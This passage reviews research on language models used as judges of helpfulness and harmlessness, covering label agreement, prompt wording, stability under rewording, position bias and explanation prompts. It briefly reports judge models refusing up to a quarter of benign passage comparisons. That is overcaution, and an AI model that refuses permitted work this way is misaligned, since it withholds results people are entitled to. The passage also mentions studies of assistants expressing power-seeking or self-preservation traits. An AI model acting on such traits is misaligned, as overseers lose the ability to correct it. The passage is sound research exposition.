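Before training assistants on a model's labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether models could recognise the better of two answers. Askell and colleagues had already written 221 pairs of answers and ranked them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. By late 2022 the best models chose the higher-ranked answer in well over 90% of these pairs, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones. Most of these tested subtle harms, and in some the worse answer was evasive. On all 438 pairs, reasoning before choosing helped the larger models significantly, and averaging over five pieces of reasoning helped a little more. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) would be competitive with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

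In another test, the judge had to classify the assistant's behavior in 254 red-teaming conversations as harmful or ethical. Accuracy improved when the judge was given examples and reasoned before answering. However, the researchers had kept only conversations that both the original worker and a reviewer placed at the same extreme of the harmfulness scale, which excluded the borderline conversations where a definition would matter most.

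These tests show that models could apply the researchers' standard to answers that the researchers, or two raters who agreed, had already sorted. They do not show how much the stated principles contributed. Measuring that would require the same judge to label the same pairs without the principles.

The assistants trained on the judge's labels provide further evidence, though it is hard to interpret. They were almost never evasive, and crowdworkers found them significantly less harmful than assistants trained on human labels. But the human labels were collected when workers chose the more harmful response and an evasive answer could win, whereas the workers who compared the finished assistants were told to penalise evasion. The assistants trained on the judge's labels may have done better largely because some of the judge's principles described what these evaluators were looking for, while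 the old instructions to workers did not.

### Separate questions for separate criteria

A prompt can state both criteria and still leave their relative weight to the judge. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, which makes it more harmless. The other answers the question fully and in good order, which makes it more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. People who must choose one response as better will weigh the two qualities differently.

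Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, therefore had crowdworkers label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A worker first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The worker then ranked the answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness.

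Workers agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels. When the researchers asked for one overall preference instead, workers agreed on 61.65%. If workers chose each answer equally often, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels, and agreed with the workers on at least 90% of them when the questions were separate but on less than 80% when there was a single question.

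In early consultations, the researchers learned that workers might find it artificial to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so they wrote one guide to the categories of harm and another to the difference between the two rankings. Some of the extra agreement may come from these guides. If so, it would support defining the criteria as much as separating them. People produced all of these labels, and a model judge may not benefit as much.

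The separate helpfulness question also uses "helpful" in an unusual sense. For Askell and colleagues, a helpful assistant attempts the task unless doing so would cause harm, but the workers had to rank the advice to the would-be killer as more helpful. A judge with safety training may resist ranking harmful advice higher, and similar resistance may explain why ChatGPT gave violent stories low scores for likability. A researcher who wants helpfulness judged without regard to harm should say so in the prompt.

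Dai and colleagues wrote one prompt for each criterion when they used GPT-4 to compare their finished assistants. They cited Chiang and Lee as evidence that GPT-4 could replace human evaluators, although that study tested neither GPT-4 nor these criteria. The helpfulness prompt lists nine factors, including accuracy, completeness, politeness and user engagement. The harmlessness prompt lists the 14 categories, but it also calls for a higher score for the response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and for more helpfulness once a response meets the safety factors. A refusal to the would-be killer is harmless but does not follow the user's instructions, so the judge must still weigh the two values even with this prompt.

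GPT-4 and human evaluators both found that three rounds of training had improved the assistant on both criteria. The researchers reported the gains as Elo scores, where a larger gap means a higher expected share of wins. On the usual Elo scale, the final assistant would be expected to beat the original on helpfulness about 80% of the time according to GPT-4's judgments and about 89% according to the human ones. For harmlessness, the figures are 82% and 80%. However, the gap between the two assistants was so large that these results are weak evidence about closer comparisons.

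The separate labels remain useful to researchers who want to balance the criteria later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on them, but notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that a trained assistant will stay within its limit on harm.

### When naming the criterion is not enough

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, began with a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 to rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail of two answers, explain its assessment, and give each answer a single overall score from 1 to 10. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. They then compared samples of the labels with human judgments, leaving out ties.

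| Kind of request | Agreement with original procedure | Agreement with revised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | unchanged |
| Other tasks | 56.6% | unchanged |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

On multiple-choice questions, the judge did no better than chance, even though the prompt named accuracy. Li and colleagues found that it tended to favour detailed and stylish answers. They suggested this was because the judge did not always know the correct answer and often failed to work through the problem before scoring.

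Their revised procedure dealt with both. For multiple-choice questions, the judge first extracted the chosen option from each answer, and the researchers compared it with the correct one. A correct answer automatically beat a wrong one. The judge compared the reasoning only when both answers were correct, and two wrong answers received no preference label. For mathematics, the researchers used a single prompt to give the judge the correct answer and instruct it to deduct points for errors in the working. The cost of labelling nine answers to a request rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

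The revision put correctness ahead of style, but it also gave the judge the correct answers, which it had lacked. A judge cannot use a definition of "helpful" to work out which of two sums is right, and Li and colleagues did not test the new priorities without the answers. Their result therefore does not show that clearer criteria alone would have improved the judgments.

After training with the original labels, human evaluators preferred the assistant's answers to those of its starting model, with a win rate of 58%, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The assistant had learned to explain more, which made good answers more attractive but introduced new errors into others. With the revised procedure, the win rate was 57% and 65.0% of answers were satisfactory. The test had only 240 requests, so the fall amounts to 11 answers and the rise to 5, and the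 rise could easily be due to chance. A developer who asked evaluators only which answer was better would have missed the decline with the original labels.

### General and specific principles

If the prompt must state a criterion, the next question is how detailed it should be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied answers in which an assistant expresses a troubling trait, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. They wrote four principles for each of five traits and had a judge use them to label pairs of answers. The judge then labelled the same pairs using nine general principles about the good of humanity, one of which was to identify the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race". They trained one reward model on each set of labels. Because the requests and answers were identical, any difference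 between the reward models should come from the principles.

Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. On some traits, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones. The general principles worked worst for an assistant's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggested that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity.

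On ordinary harmlessness, the reward model trained with the general principles beat the one trained with the specific principles. The test used 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was more harmless. A version of the general-principles model trained on a broader set of requests also beat a reward model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The specific principles covered power and self-preservation, so they gave little guidance about insults or dangerous advice. A detailed criterion can improve verdicts on the harms it names but help less with harms it leaves out.

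This result partly supports the rival view that capable models already understand ordinary words. A large judge could start from "the good of humanity" and reach a standard of harmlessness that crowdworkers shared. On the troubling traits, the general principles seemed to work only for the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters, although smaller ones learned ordinary harmlessness fairly well. The judge that supplied the labels always had 175 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how a smaller judge would interpret such principles. Both sets of principles also named some value, so comparing them cannot show how a judge performs without one.

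A short principle also leaves a moral decision to the judge model. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains, drawing on Kundu and colleagues, the model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. It may favour the perspectives most common there, and developers may find this hard to detect before release.

### Positive and negative wording

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested 185 principles one at a time. Some were general, such as choosing the better, more helpful or less harmful response, while others named particular behaviours. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, applied each principle to the same 1,800 conversations, each with two responses and a recorded human preference. This gave 333,000 verdicts to compare with the human preferences.

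The researchers found that positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched human preferences more closely than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". The negative wording makes the judge reverse the meaning twice, which may be harder for a small model than for a large one. Principles about behaviour also did better than principles about traits.

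Assistants trained on a constitution, however, followed its negatively worded principles well and struggled with the positive ones. The wording that best predicts human choices is therefore not always the one an assistant learns best, so a developer would need to check both how well a wording predicts those choices and how well an assistant learns it.

A long list of principles may not be necessary. Kyrychenko and colleagues cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 by removing overlap, and the assistant trained on the shorter version still did well on safety and reasoning. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles a model used to rewrite its answers hardly affected harmlessness scores, though using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied.

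Instructions for a judge still need careful drafting. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a language model to turn general statements into such instructions, and had to correct about one in nine. One draft asked for the response that "seems like a friend", when they meant that the *assistant* should seem like one.

### Three prompts for the painkiller pair

The following invented prompts would each come after the user's question and the two answers. The first asks one overall question:

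> Which answer is better? Reply with A or B.

If the prompt contains only an instruction to choose an answer, a researcher cannot tell from the verdict which consideration decided the choice. When two judges disagree, the researcher also cannot tell whether they interpreted the answers differently or applied different criteria.

The second version asks two questions, preferably in separate runs so that the first verdict cannot influence the second:

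> Which answer gives the user more accurate and usable information for the question asked? Ignore whether giving the information could cause harm. Reply with A, B or tie.

> Which answer is less likely to cause or assist harm to the user or others? Count harm from missing information as well as from bad advice. Reply with A, B or tie.

A does better on the first question, provided that its dose is correct, because B gives no dose. The judge still has to know whether it is correct, and the example of the multiple-choice questions shows how badly a judge can do at this. The second question is harder because A's dose could be dangerous for someone with liver disease, while B could leave a user guessing late at night when the pharmacies are closed. Without the sentence about missing information, the judge would have more reason to choose B, in keeping with Askell and colleagues' distinction between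 causing harm and withholding a benefit. Whoever writes the definition makes that moral choice for the judge. The two questions also leave open which answer the judge should choose when A does better on one and B on the other.

The third prompt is a conditional rule:

> Decide whether the user is seeking help to harm themselves or someone else. If so, choose the less harmful answer. If not, choose the more helpful one. State your decision about the user, then reply with A or B.

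If a user mentions only back pain, the judge should follow the rule by choosing the more helpful answer, which is probably A. Unlike the other two prompts, the rule sets a priority between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, that priority depends on the request, and an innocent request can receive a dangerous answer. If A recommended twice the safe dose, the judge would still have to choose the more helpful answer, and would reject A only if it treated accuracy and safety as requirements for helpfulness.

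The judge may also misclassify the request. Li and colleagues used a similar check to find harmful answers, asking GPT-4 whether a question was malicious and whether the answer contained a suitable warning. GPT-4 correctly judged whether an answer was harmful about 88% of the time. Their prompt defined a malicious question by a list of topics that included drugs and self-harm, so a judge that followed it literally might treat an ordinary question about painkillers as malicious. Under the rule above, the judge considers the user's purpose instead, but a person planning an overdose could send the same question as a person with a sore back.

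Doubt about the request carries over into the verdict. If q is the probability that the judge classifies the request as harmful, the probability that it chooses A is

P(A) = (1 − q) × h + q × s,

where h is the probability that it finds A more helpful and s the probability that it finds A less harmful. With h = 0.9 and s = 0.4, P(A) is 0.85 when q is 0.1 and 0.65 when q is 0.5, although the judge's opinion of the two answers is the same. For this reason the prompt asks the judge to state its decision about the user, which a researcher can then compare with people's decisions separately from the final choice.

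## The view that verdicts must be tested for stability whatever the prompt says

On a third view, a model that compares answers is a measuring instrument, and anyone who relies on it must test whether its verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Good wording may make the verdicts more stable, but only a test can show whether it has. For example, a researcher might define harmlessness carefully, collect verdicts on 1,000 pairs of answers, and then find that 100 verdicts change when "less harmful" in the prompt is replaced with "safer". This can happen even with a capable model and a clear definition.

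Average agreement with humans cannot replace a stability test. A judge might pick the same answer as people on 80% of pairs under each of two wordings. Its two sets of verdicts are identical if it makes its errors on the same pairs both times, but they differ on 40% of pairs if the errors never overlap, because 20% go wrong under one wording and another 20% under the other. In general, two sets of forced choices that each match people on a share a of pairs, with a at least one half, can differ on a share of up to 2(1 − a).

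A judge can be stable without being accurate, like the one that always prints "1". Supporters of this view think a judge must be stable before its accuracy is worth discussing.

### Separating rewording from random variation

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets. The judges checked whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages for a search query, and chose the better of two assistants' answers. For the last task, the researchers used 130 pairs from MT-bench on which at least two people had voted and a clear majority had preferred one answer.

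For each task they wrote five short instructions that were meant to ask for the same decision. One instruction for assistants' answers asks which response is "better", another which is "of higher quality". Each item came with two of the five instructions, and the judge answered each instruction twice, giving four verdicts. Verdicts under the same instruction show the judge's repeat agreement, and verdicts under different instructions show its agreement across wordings. Rewording sensitivity is the difference:

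loss = repeat agreement − agreement across wordings.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence, for example, its repeat agreement was 0.998 and its agreement across wordings 0.792, a loss of 0.206.

The painkiller pair shows why the subtraction is needed. Suppose the judge draws its verdict at random according to its probabilities, choosing A with probability 0.69 under one wording and 0.40 under the other. Then

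repeat agreement, first wording: 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 0.572

repeat agreement, second wording: 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.520

agreement across wordings: 0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.60 = 0.462

loss: (0.572 + 0.520) / 2 − 0.462 ≈ 0.084.

Verdicts differ 54% of the time between the two wordings, but they also differ 45% of the time under a single wording, so the rewording accounts for only the gap between those rates.

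If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings, the expected loss is

½ Σ (p_k − q_k)².

The loss is above zero whenever the wording changes the probabilities at all, so Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether it exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss they considered meaningful in practice. They chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, so the test is less strict than if they had fixed the threshold in advance.

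Random variation can also hide sensitivity to wording. If the judge of the painkiller pair always took the more probable token, it would choose A every time under one wording and B every time under the other, and the loss would be 1 instead of 0.084. The researchers encountered this problem when they ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that runs a model as part of a larger program. The harness sent Haiku the items in batches of fifty. On assistants' answers, Haiku's repeat agreement fell from 0.965 to 0.881, and its measured loss fell from 0.081 to 0.012. The smaller loss made Haiku look more stable, although it had become less consistent overall. The researchers therefore ran all but one of the judges at temperature zero and excluded results with repeat agreement below 0.90 from their averages.

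### Losses across 25 judges

The averages below exclude 11 of the 98 results because of low repeat agreement. The last column shows whether the loss was reliably above 0.02 after the researchers grouped the judges by the company that trained them.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges included | Average loss | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
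| Factuality of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Better of two answers | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

A loss of 0.045 means that rewording changed four or five more verdicts per hundred than repetition did. Restoring the excluded results lowers the coherence loss to 0.158 and changes the other losses by 0.005 or less.

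Grouping the judges by vendor decided the outcome for both pairwise tasks. Seven of the 25 judges came from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so a shared weakness would otherwise count seven times. Treating the judges as independent would have put all four losses above the threshold. Grouping them made the margins of error about 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide, and the loss for assistants' answers narrowly missed the threshold.

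The loss may still matter even though it missed the threshold. When Bellibatlu and colleagues kept the judges fixed and varied only the sample of source questions, the 95% interval for assistants' answers ran from 0.040 to 0.066, so rewording clearly affected these judges by more than 0.02 on average. It is uncertain whether judges from other companies would be affected as much.

Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. Most changes had been by a single point, and when the researchers merged ratings of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. But a two-way choice can hide a change, because a judge whose probability for answer A drops from 0.9 to 0.6 still chooses A at temperature zero. A developer who trains on soft labels would therefore see an effect of rewording that the figures for pairwise comparison do not show.

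Individual judges also varied widely around the average. On assistants' answers, Llama 4 Scout lost 0.131 and Gemma 4 31B only 0.004. Size did not explain such differences among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the only family in which the researchers could check. A developer cannot assume that a larger model will be less sensitive to wording, and would have to measure each candidate.

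Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the requests to compare passages about COVID-19, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Haiku refused none. Rewording the prompt can change whether a judge refuses, so dropping the refusals removes part of the effect under study. Harmlessness comparisons include far more sensitive material than these passages, and judges may refuse the pairs that a developer most needs them to decide.

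### Flaws in the first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after review. They had described its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but had written them into the program's code. They had also put the correct candidate first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both accurate and stable. In one factuality instruction, they asked whether a text contained errors, while in the others they asked whether it was correct. A judge that answered both questions properly gave opposite replies, which they counted as instability.

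In the earlier version, the researchers concluded that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. They based that claim on three judges from one company and later retracted it. In the new data, differences between judges are about as large as differences between tasks.

The rebuilt version also had hidden faults before release. At one stage, the pair of instructions assigned to an item gave away the correct answer. The researchers found such faults by checking how well simple rules that don't depend on the meaning of the texts would score. In the released data, always choosing the longer answer is right 50.8% of the time on assistants' answers. The researchers also confirmed that no judge was stable only because it gave nearly the same verdict to everything.

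Nobody has independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. A short, correct answer may be "better" for a hurried user without being "of higher quality", and a judge that distinguished the two would score lower for doing so. The study also has no OpenAI judge and uses only English. The main gap for helpfulness and harmlessness is that the instructions neither name these criteria nor define any others. The results show that short, general instructions can give unstable verdicts, but a full definition might make them more stable.

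### Repeating one comparison fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan looked more closely at random variation. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at the default temperature. They could choose A, B or a tie. For each question, Yagubyan calculated the flip rate, the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict.

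The average flip rate was 13.6%, but it was uneven across questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and for each judge 8 of the 29 questions had a rate above 20%. Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20%, two runs differ 32% of the time.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across the fifty runs, so some of the flips may reflect position bias instead of chance. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers run the models, but if the order still varied, position bias could also explain some of them.

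A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation. A single run matched the majority verdict of all fifty runs 86.6% of the time, and a vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On questions with flip rates of 10% or more, a vote needed 15 runs to match it 90% of the time.

Voting does not remove the effect of the prompt's wording, however. In the painkiller example, 11 runs would give a majority for A with probability 0.91 under the first wording and a majority for B with probability 0.75 under the second. With more runs, both majorities would become more likely, and so would disagreement between the two prompts.

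Yagubyan also tested a second prompt on ten questions, with twenty runs for each judge and prompt. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question (25%). Yagubyan calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but the first names helpfulness, correctness and completeness, while the second asks which response better satisfies the request and tells the judge to think step by step. Yagubyan also did not report how often the most common verdict would have changed if the judges had repeated the first prompt, and on close questions it could change by chance. The 25% is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of rewording than the losses in JudgeSense, which already exclude the effect of repetition.

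### Preferences between equal answers

A judge that allows ties should call a tie when the two answers are identical. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call a preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the weak current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

In their main study, two Qwen models saw 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a collection of requests with preferred and rejected answers, each paired with an exact copy of itself. Under both a neutral and a strict prompt, neither model ever named a winner. With no errors in 102 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is

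1 − 0.05^(1/102) ≈ 2.9%.

The researchers repeated the test with two other models. Under the neutral prompt, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, named a winner between exact copies in 2 of 102 trials. Such false preferences appear to be rare, but a judge can pass this test just by detecting that the texts match.

Differently worded answers of equal quality were much harder to judge. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote answers to ten tasks, each with a checklist of five requirements, and formed 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements. Three models judged every pair in both orders.

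| Judge | Named a winner | Same answer won both times | Same position won both times | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% of verdicts | 2 pairs | 58 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 pairs | 32 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 pairs | 5 pairs | 21 pairs |

All three models had called a tie on every pair of identical, non-blank answers. The columns also separate two faults that the overall rate combines. Llama almost always chose by position, whereas Qwen2.5-14B often preferred the same text in either position. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because two answers that meet the same checklist can still differ in clarity.

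To rule out such differences, Usami and colleagues also used short programs that they could prove equivalent by running them on every permitted input. Three newer models compared 96 pairs of equivalent but differently written programs and judged every pair a tie, whichever program came first. The models also picked the correct program over a faulty one in the great majority of cases. Newer models can therefore recognise equal answers when the criterion is exact, but no such proof can show that two answers are equally helpful or harmless.

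Prompts can reduce false preferences, but some also make a model miss real differences. A stricter prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's rate of false preferences on the checklist pairs from 25.8% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the model chose it 94% of the time under the original prompt and 50% under the strict one, and the lost verdicts became ties. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, a strict prompt reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B chose the preferred answer from 82.4% to 58.8%, while gpt-oss-120b's rate fell only from 89.2% to 86.8%. A developer who tests only for false preferences could therefore adopt a prompt that makes a judge miss modest improvements.

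Usami and colleagues also found a serious weakness that the average didn't show. In a larger set of 485 requests, a Qwen3.5 model with the strict prompt chose the preferred answer in about 80% of comparisons, but in only 58 of 154 (38%) when the requests had precise formatting or content instructions.

A prompt that forces a choice makes the judge name a false winner whenever two answers are equally good. Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues do, helps. If the answers are identical, swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so the first position gets the same probability p both times and each answer's label is (p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 0.5. If the answers are equally good but worded differently, averaging removes position bias but not bias toward a style.

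### Consistency without human labels

A developer can also look for contradictions among a judge's own verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each, and each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The paper measured the share of pairs on which the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, and the smallest number of the 30 verdicts per question that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no ranking fits its verdicts.

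Judges compared answers from six models of very different ability in an easy set, and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone in a hard set. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. On the hard set's safety questions, the rate ranged from 22.8% to 58.1% across the 13 judges. The hard set is the better guide to how judges would perform when labeling training data, because that task also involves comparing similar answers from one model.

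Conflicts between orders account for most of the second measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes per question on the hard set. It gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs, each of which needs at least one change. Circular preferences therefore added about 0.3 changes per question. The conflicts between orders reflect both position bias and random variation, because Feng and colleagues ran the judges once in each order at the default temperature.

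Across the 13 judges, those with more contradictions also made more errors when checked against human labels. The rank correlation was 0.89 on questions from RewardBench 2 and 0.80 on a set of deliberately misleading answers. A developer can therefore use consistency to help choose among judges before collecting any human verdicts, although a consistency test won't detect an error that a judge makes every time.

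The study also offers some support for stating the criterion in the prompt. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges changed their standards from one pair of answers to the next, so they had each judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Conflicts between orders fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%, so most of the contradictions remained.

People were inconsistent as well. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, and their verdicts on the two orders conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between individuals, while each model's figure compares the model with itself.

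### When rankings survive rewording

For someone who only wants to know which assistant is better, changed verdicts, like wrong ones, need not matter if they fall evenly on both assistants. Suppose a judge prefers assistant A on 110 of 200 requests and assistant B on 90, and a new wording changes 20 verdicts. If ten change in each direction, A still leads 110 to 90, but if all 20 move from A to B, B leads by the same margin. A measure of how many verdicts change, such as the one in JudgeSense, would be the same in both cases.

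Some rankings hold when the prompt changes. The P-GRPO paper (2026), which presents a method for training language models, reports that its ranking of systems held under three judge prompts. Human-written stories also stayed ahead of GPT-2's when Chiang and Lee changed their prompt. Such checks support a particular ranking, especially where the systems differ clearly, but they provide little evidence about two closely matched versions of one assistant. Feng and colleagues found that different prompts barely altered how consistent a small Qwen model was. This doesn't show that its verdicts were stable, because a judge can contradict itself equally often under two prompts while giving different verdicts on the same pairs.

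A developer can check both the ranking and the individual verdicts on the requests that the judge will face. Testing 200 pairs with two wordings, two orders and two runs of each combination requires 1,600 verdicts. Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 verdicts from an inexpensive model cost less than $7, so the check could cost under a dollar, though a leading model would cost more.

The choice of requests matters because, as Ding and colleagues (2026) found, edits to a rubric can preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark while lowering its agreement on other data, by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. A developer who revises a rubric and rechecks it only on the old benchmark could miss a large change in the labels used for training.

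## Whether explanations, examples and detailed instructions help

A judge prompt can also ask for an explanation, show worked examples, give the judge a role or list steps to follow. The three views imply different effects for these additions. If a capable model already understands the task, they should change little. If reliability depends on stating the criterion, detailed instructions should help most. If only testing can establish reliability, how much the additions help, if at all, should vary between judges and tasks.

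### Explaining a rating

Chiang and Lee returned to ratings of single texts in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023). They mainly varied the end of the prompt, which tells the model how to reply. A June 2023 version of ChatGPT rated texts from two datasets that people had already scored. SummEval has 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat has 360 replies in 60 conversations. Each rating was the average score from 20 outputs.

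They compared four endings:

- Score only: a form marked "scores ONLY", with a blank for the rating.
- Free answer: a question, such as how coherent the summary is, with no limit on the form of the reply.
- Rating, then explanation.
- Analysis, then rating.

The score-only ending came from G-Eval, a rating method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) presented in *G-EVAL*. In G-Eval, the model also writes a list of evaluation steps, which the researcher adds to the prompt. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between ChatGPT's ratings and human ratings on SummEval. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

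| Ending | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Score only, with model-written steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

For coherence, a straight-line fit to ChatGPT's ratings accounts for much more of the variation in human ratings (r²) when ChatGPT analyses the text first, 40% compared with 12% when the prompt asks only for a score. Chiang and Lee advised always asking ChatGPT to analyse before scoring or explain afterwards, and found neither order clearly better.

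Much of the improvement, however, came without any explanation from the model. The free-answer ending raised seven of the eight correlations across the two datasets, although ChatGPT usually replied with just a number. Chiang and Lee concluded that what the model is allowed to write matters more than its actual reply. But their free-answer question also restated the criterion. The coherence question was how well the sentences fit together, and the groundedness question in Topical-Chat was whether the reply used a supplied fact. The correlation for groundedness rose from 0.358 to 0.563, and ending the prompt with a plain question may account for part of that increase.

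Giving a rating followed by an explanation did better than the free answer on only four of the eight attributes. Giving the analysis first did better than the free answer on all four SummEval attributes, though by just 0.002 on fluency. The analysis-first results on Topical-Chat are uncertain because the same correlations appear in two tables that are supposed to use different calculations.

### Why a later explanation might improve a rating

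When a model gives its rating before its explanation, the request for an explanation can affect the rating, but the explanation can't, because the model hasn't written it yet. Chiang and Lee suggested that a model asked to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to those people give are easier to explain.

They did not test this account, and its second half is doubtful for helpfulness, since a high rating for a long, well-formatted answer is easy to justify even if the answer is wrong. Asking for reasons may simply spread the scores out, which would also fit their results. Liu, Iter and colleagues had noticed that when a model may reply only with a number, one score often dominates, such as 3 on a five-point scale. If nearly all 20 outputs are 3, their average hardly distinguishes a good summary from a poor one.

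The effect of temperature is consistent with this. When Chiang and Lee lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes the most probable score more dominant, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with G-Eval's method. When the model gave a rating followed by an explanation, the correlation fell only from 0.557 to 0.548. The comparison is imperfect because they drew only 5 outputs per rating at the lower temperature.

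A researcher could distinguish between the two accounts by asking for something unrelated after the rating, such as a translation of the summary's first sentence. If the correlation rose just as much, ease of explanation could not explain the increase. Either way, a researcher who wants only the rating can ask for an explanation and stop the model before it writes one.

### Evaluation steps and mismatched criteria

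The model-written steps in G-Eval are meant to help when a short definition is not enough. Liu, Iter and colleagues found only a small benefit with GPT-4, whose average rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them.

Chiang and Lee found that the steps had mixed effects with ChatGPT. On SummEval, the steps improved three correlations and lowered the one for fluency, all by statistically significant amounts (see the table above). On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference to the correlations for three attributes and lowered the one for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. When ChatGPT also explained its ratings, the steps raised the correlations for three Topical-Chat attributes and again lowered the one for groundedness.

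Chiang and Lee attributed the weak effect to the steps, which often just paraphrase the criterion. The steps for fluency, for instance, are to read the summary, evaluate its fluency and provide the rating. Steps can also change the criterion. SummEval defines coherence as good structure and organisation, but one model-written step for coherence is to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which is closer to relevance.

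A changed criterion can reduce a model's agreement with human raters more when the model explains itself. G-Eval's released fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while SummEval's human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 and different criteria. Chiang and Lee found that this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when ChatGPT analysed the text before rating it, probably because the analysis made it follow the written criteria more closely. They therefore recommended giving the model the same instructions as the human raters.

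That advice is hard to follow for helpfulness and harmlessness because Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what the two words meant. A judge that applies a precise definition of harm may agree with those workers less often, even if its definition is better than theirs.

### A preamble about being helpful and honest

Chiang and Lee also placed a short description of a good assistant before their usual prompt. They call this description the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest, harmless". It describes the model as an AI assistant that tries to be helpful, polite, honest and "emotionally aware", among other things, but does not include the word "harmless".

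With this preamble, the correlation for coherence under G-Eval's method fell from 0.450 to 0.325, and the other three correlations fell too. Correlations changed less when the prompt ended by asking for reasons. For coherence, the correlation fell from 0.635 to 0.596 when the model gave its analysis before the rating, and rose from 0.557 to 0.596 when it gave the rating before an explanation. The runs with the preamble used 5 outputs per rating instead of 20, although the researchers had found that using more than five made little difference.

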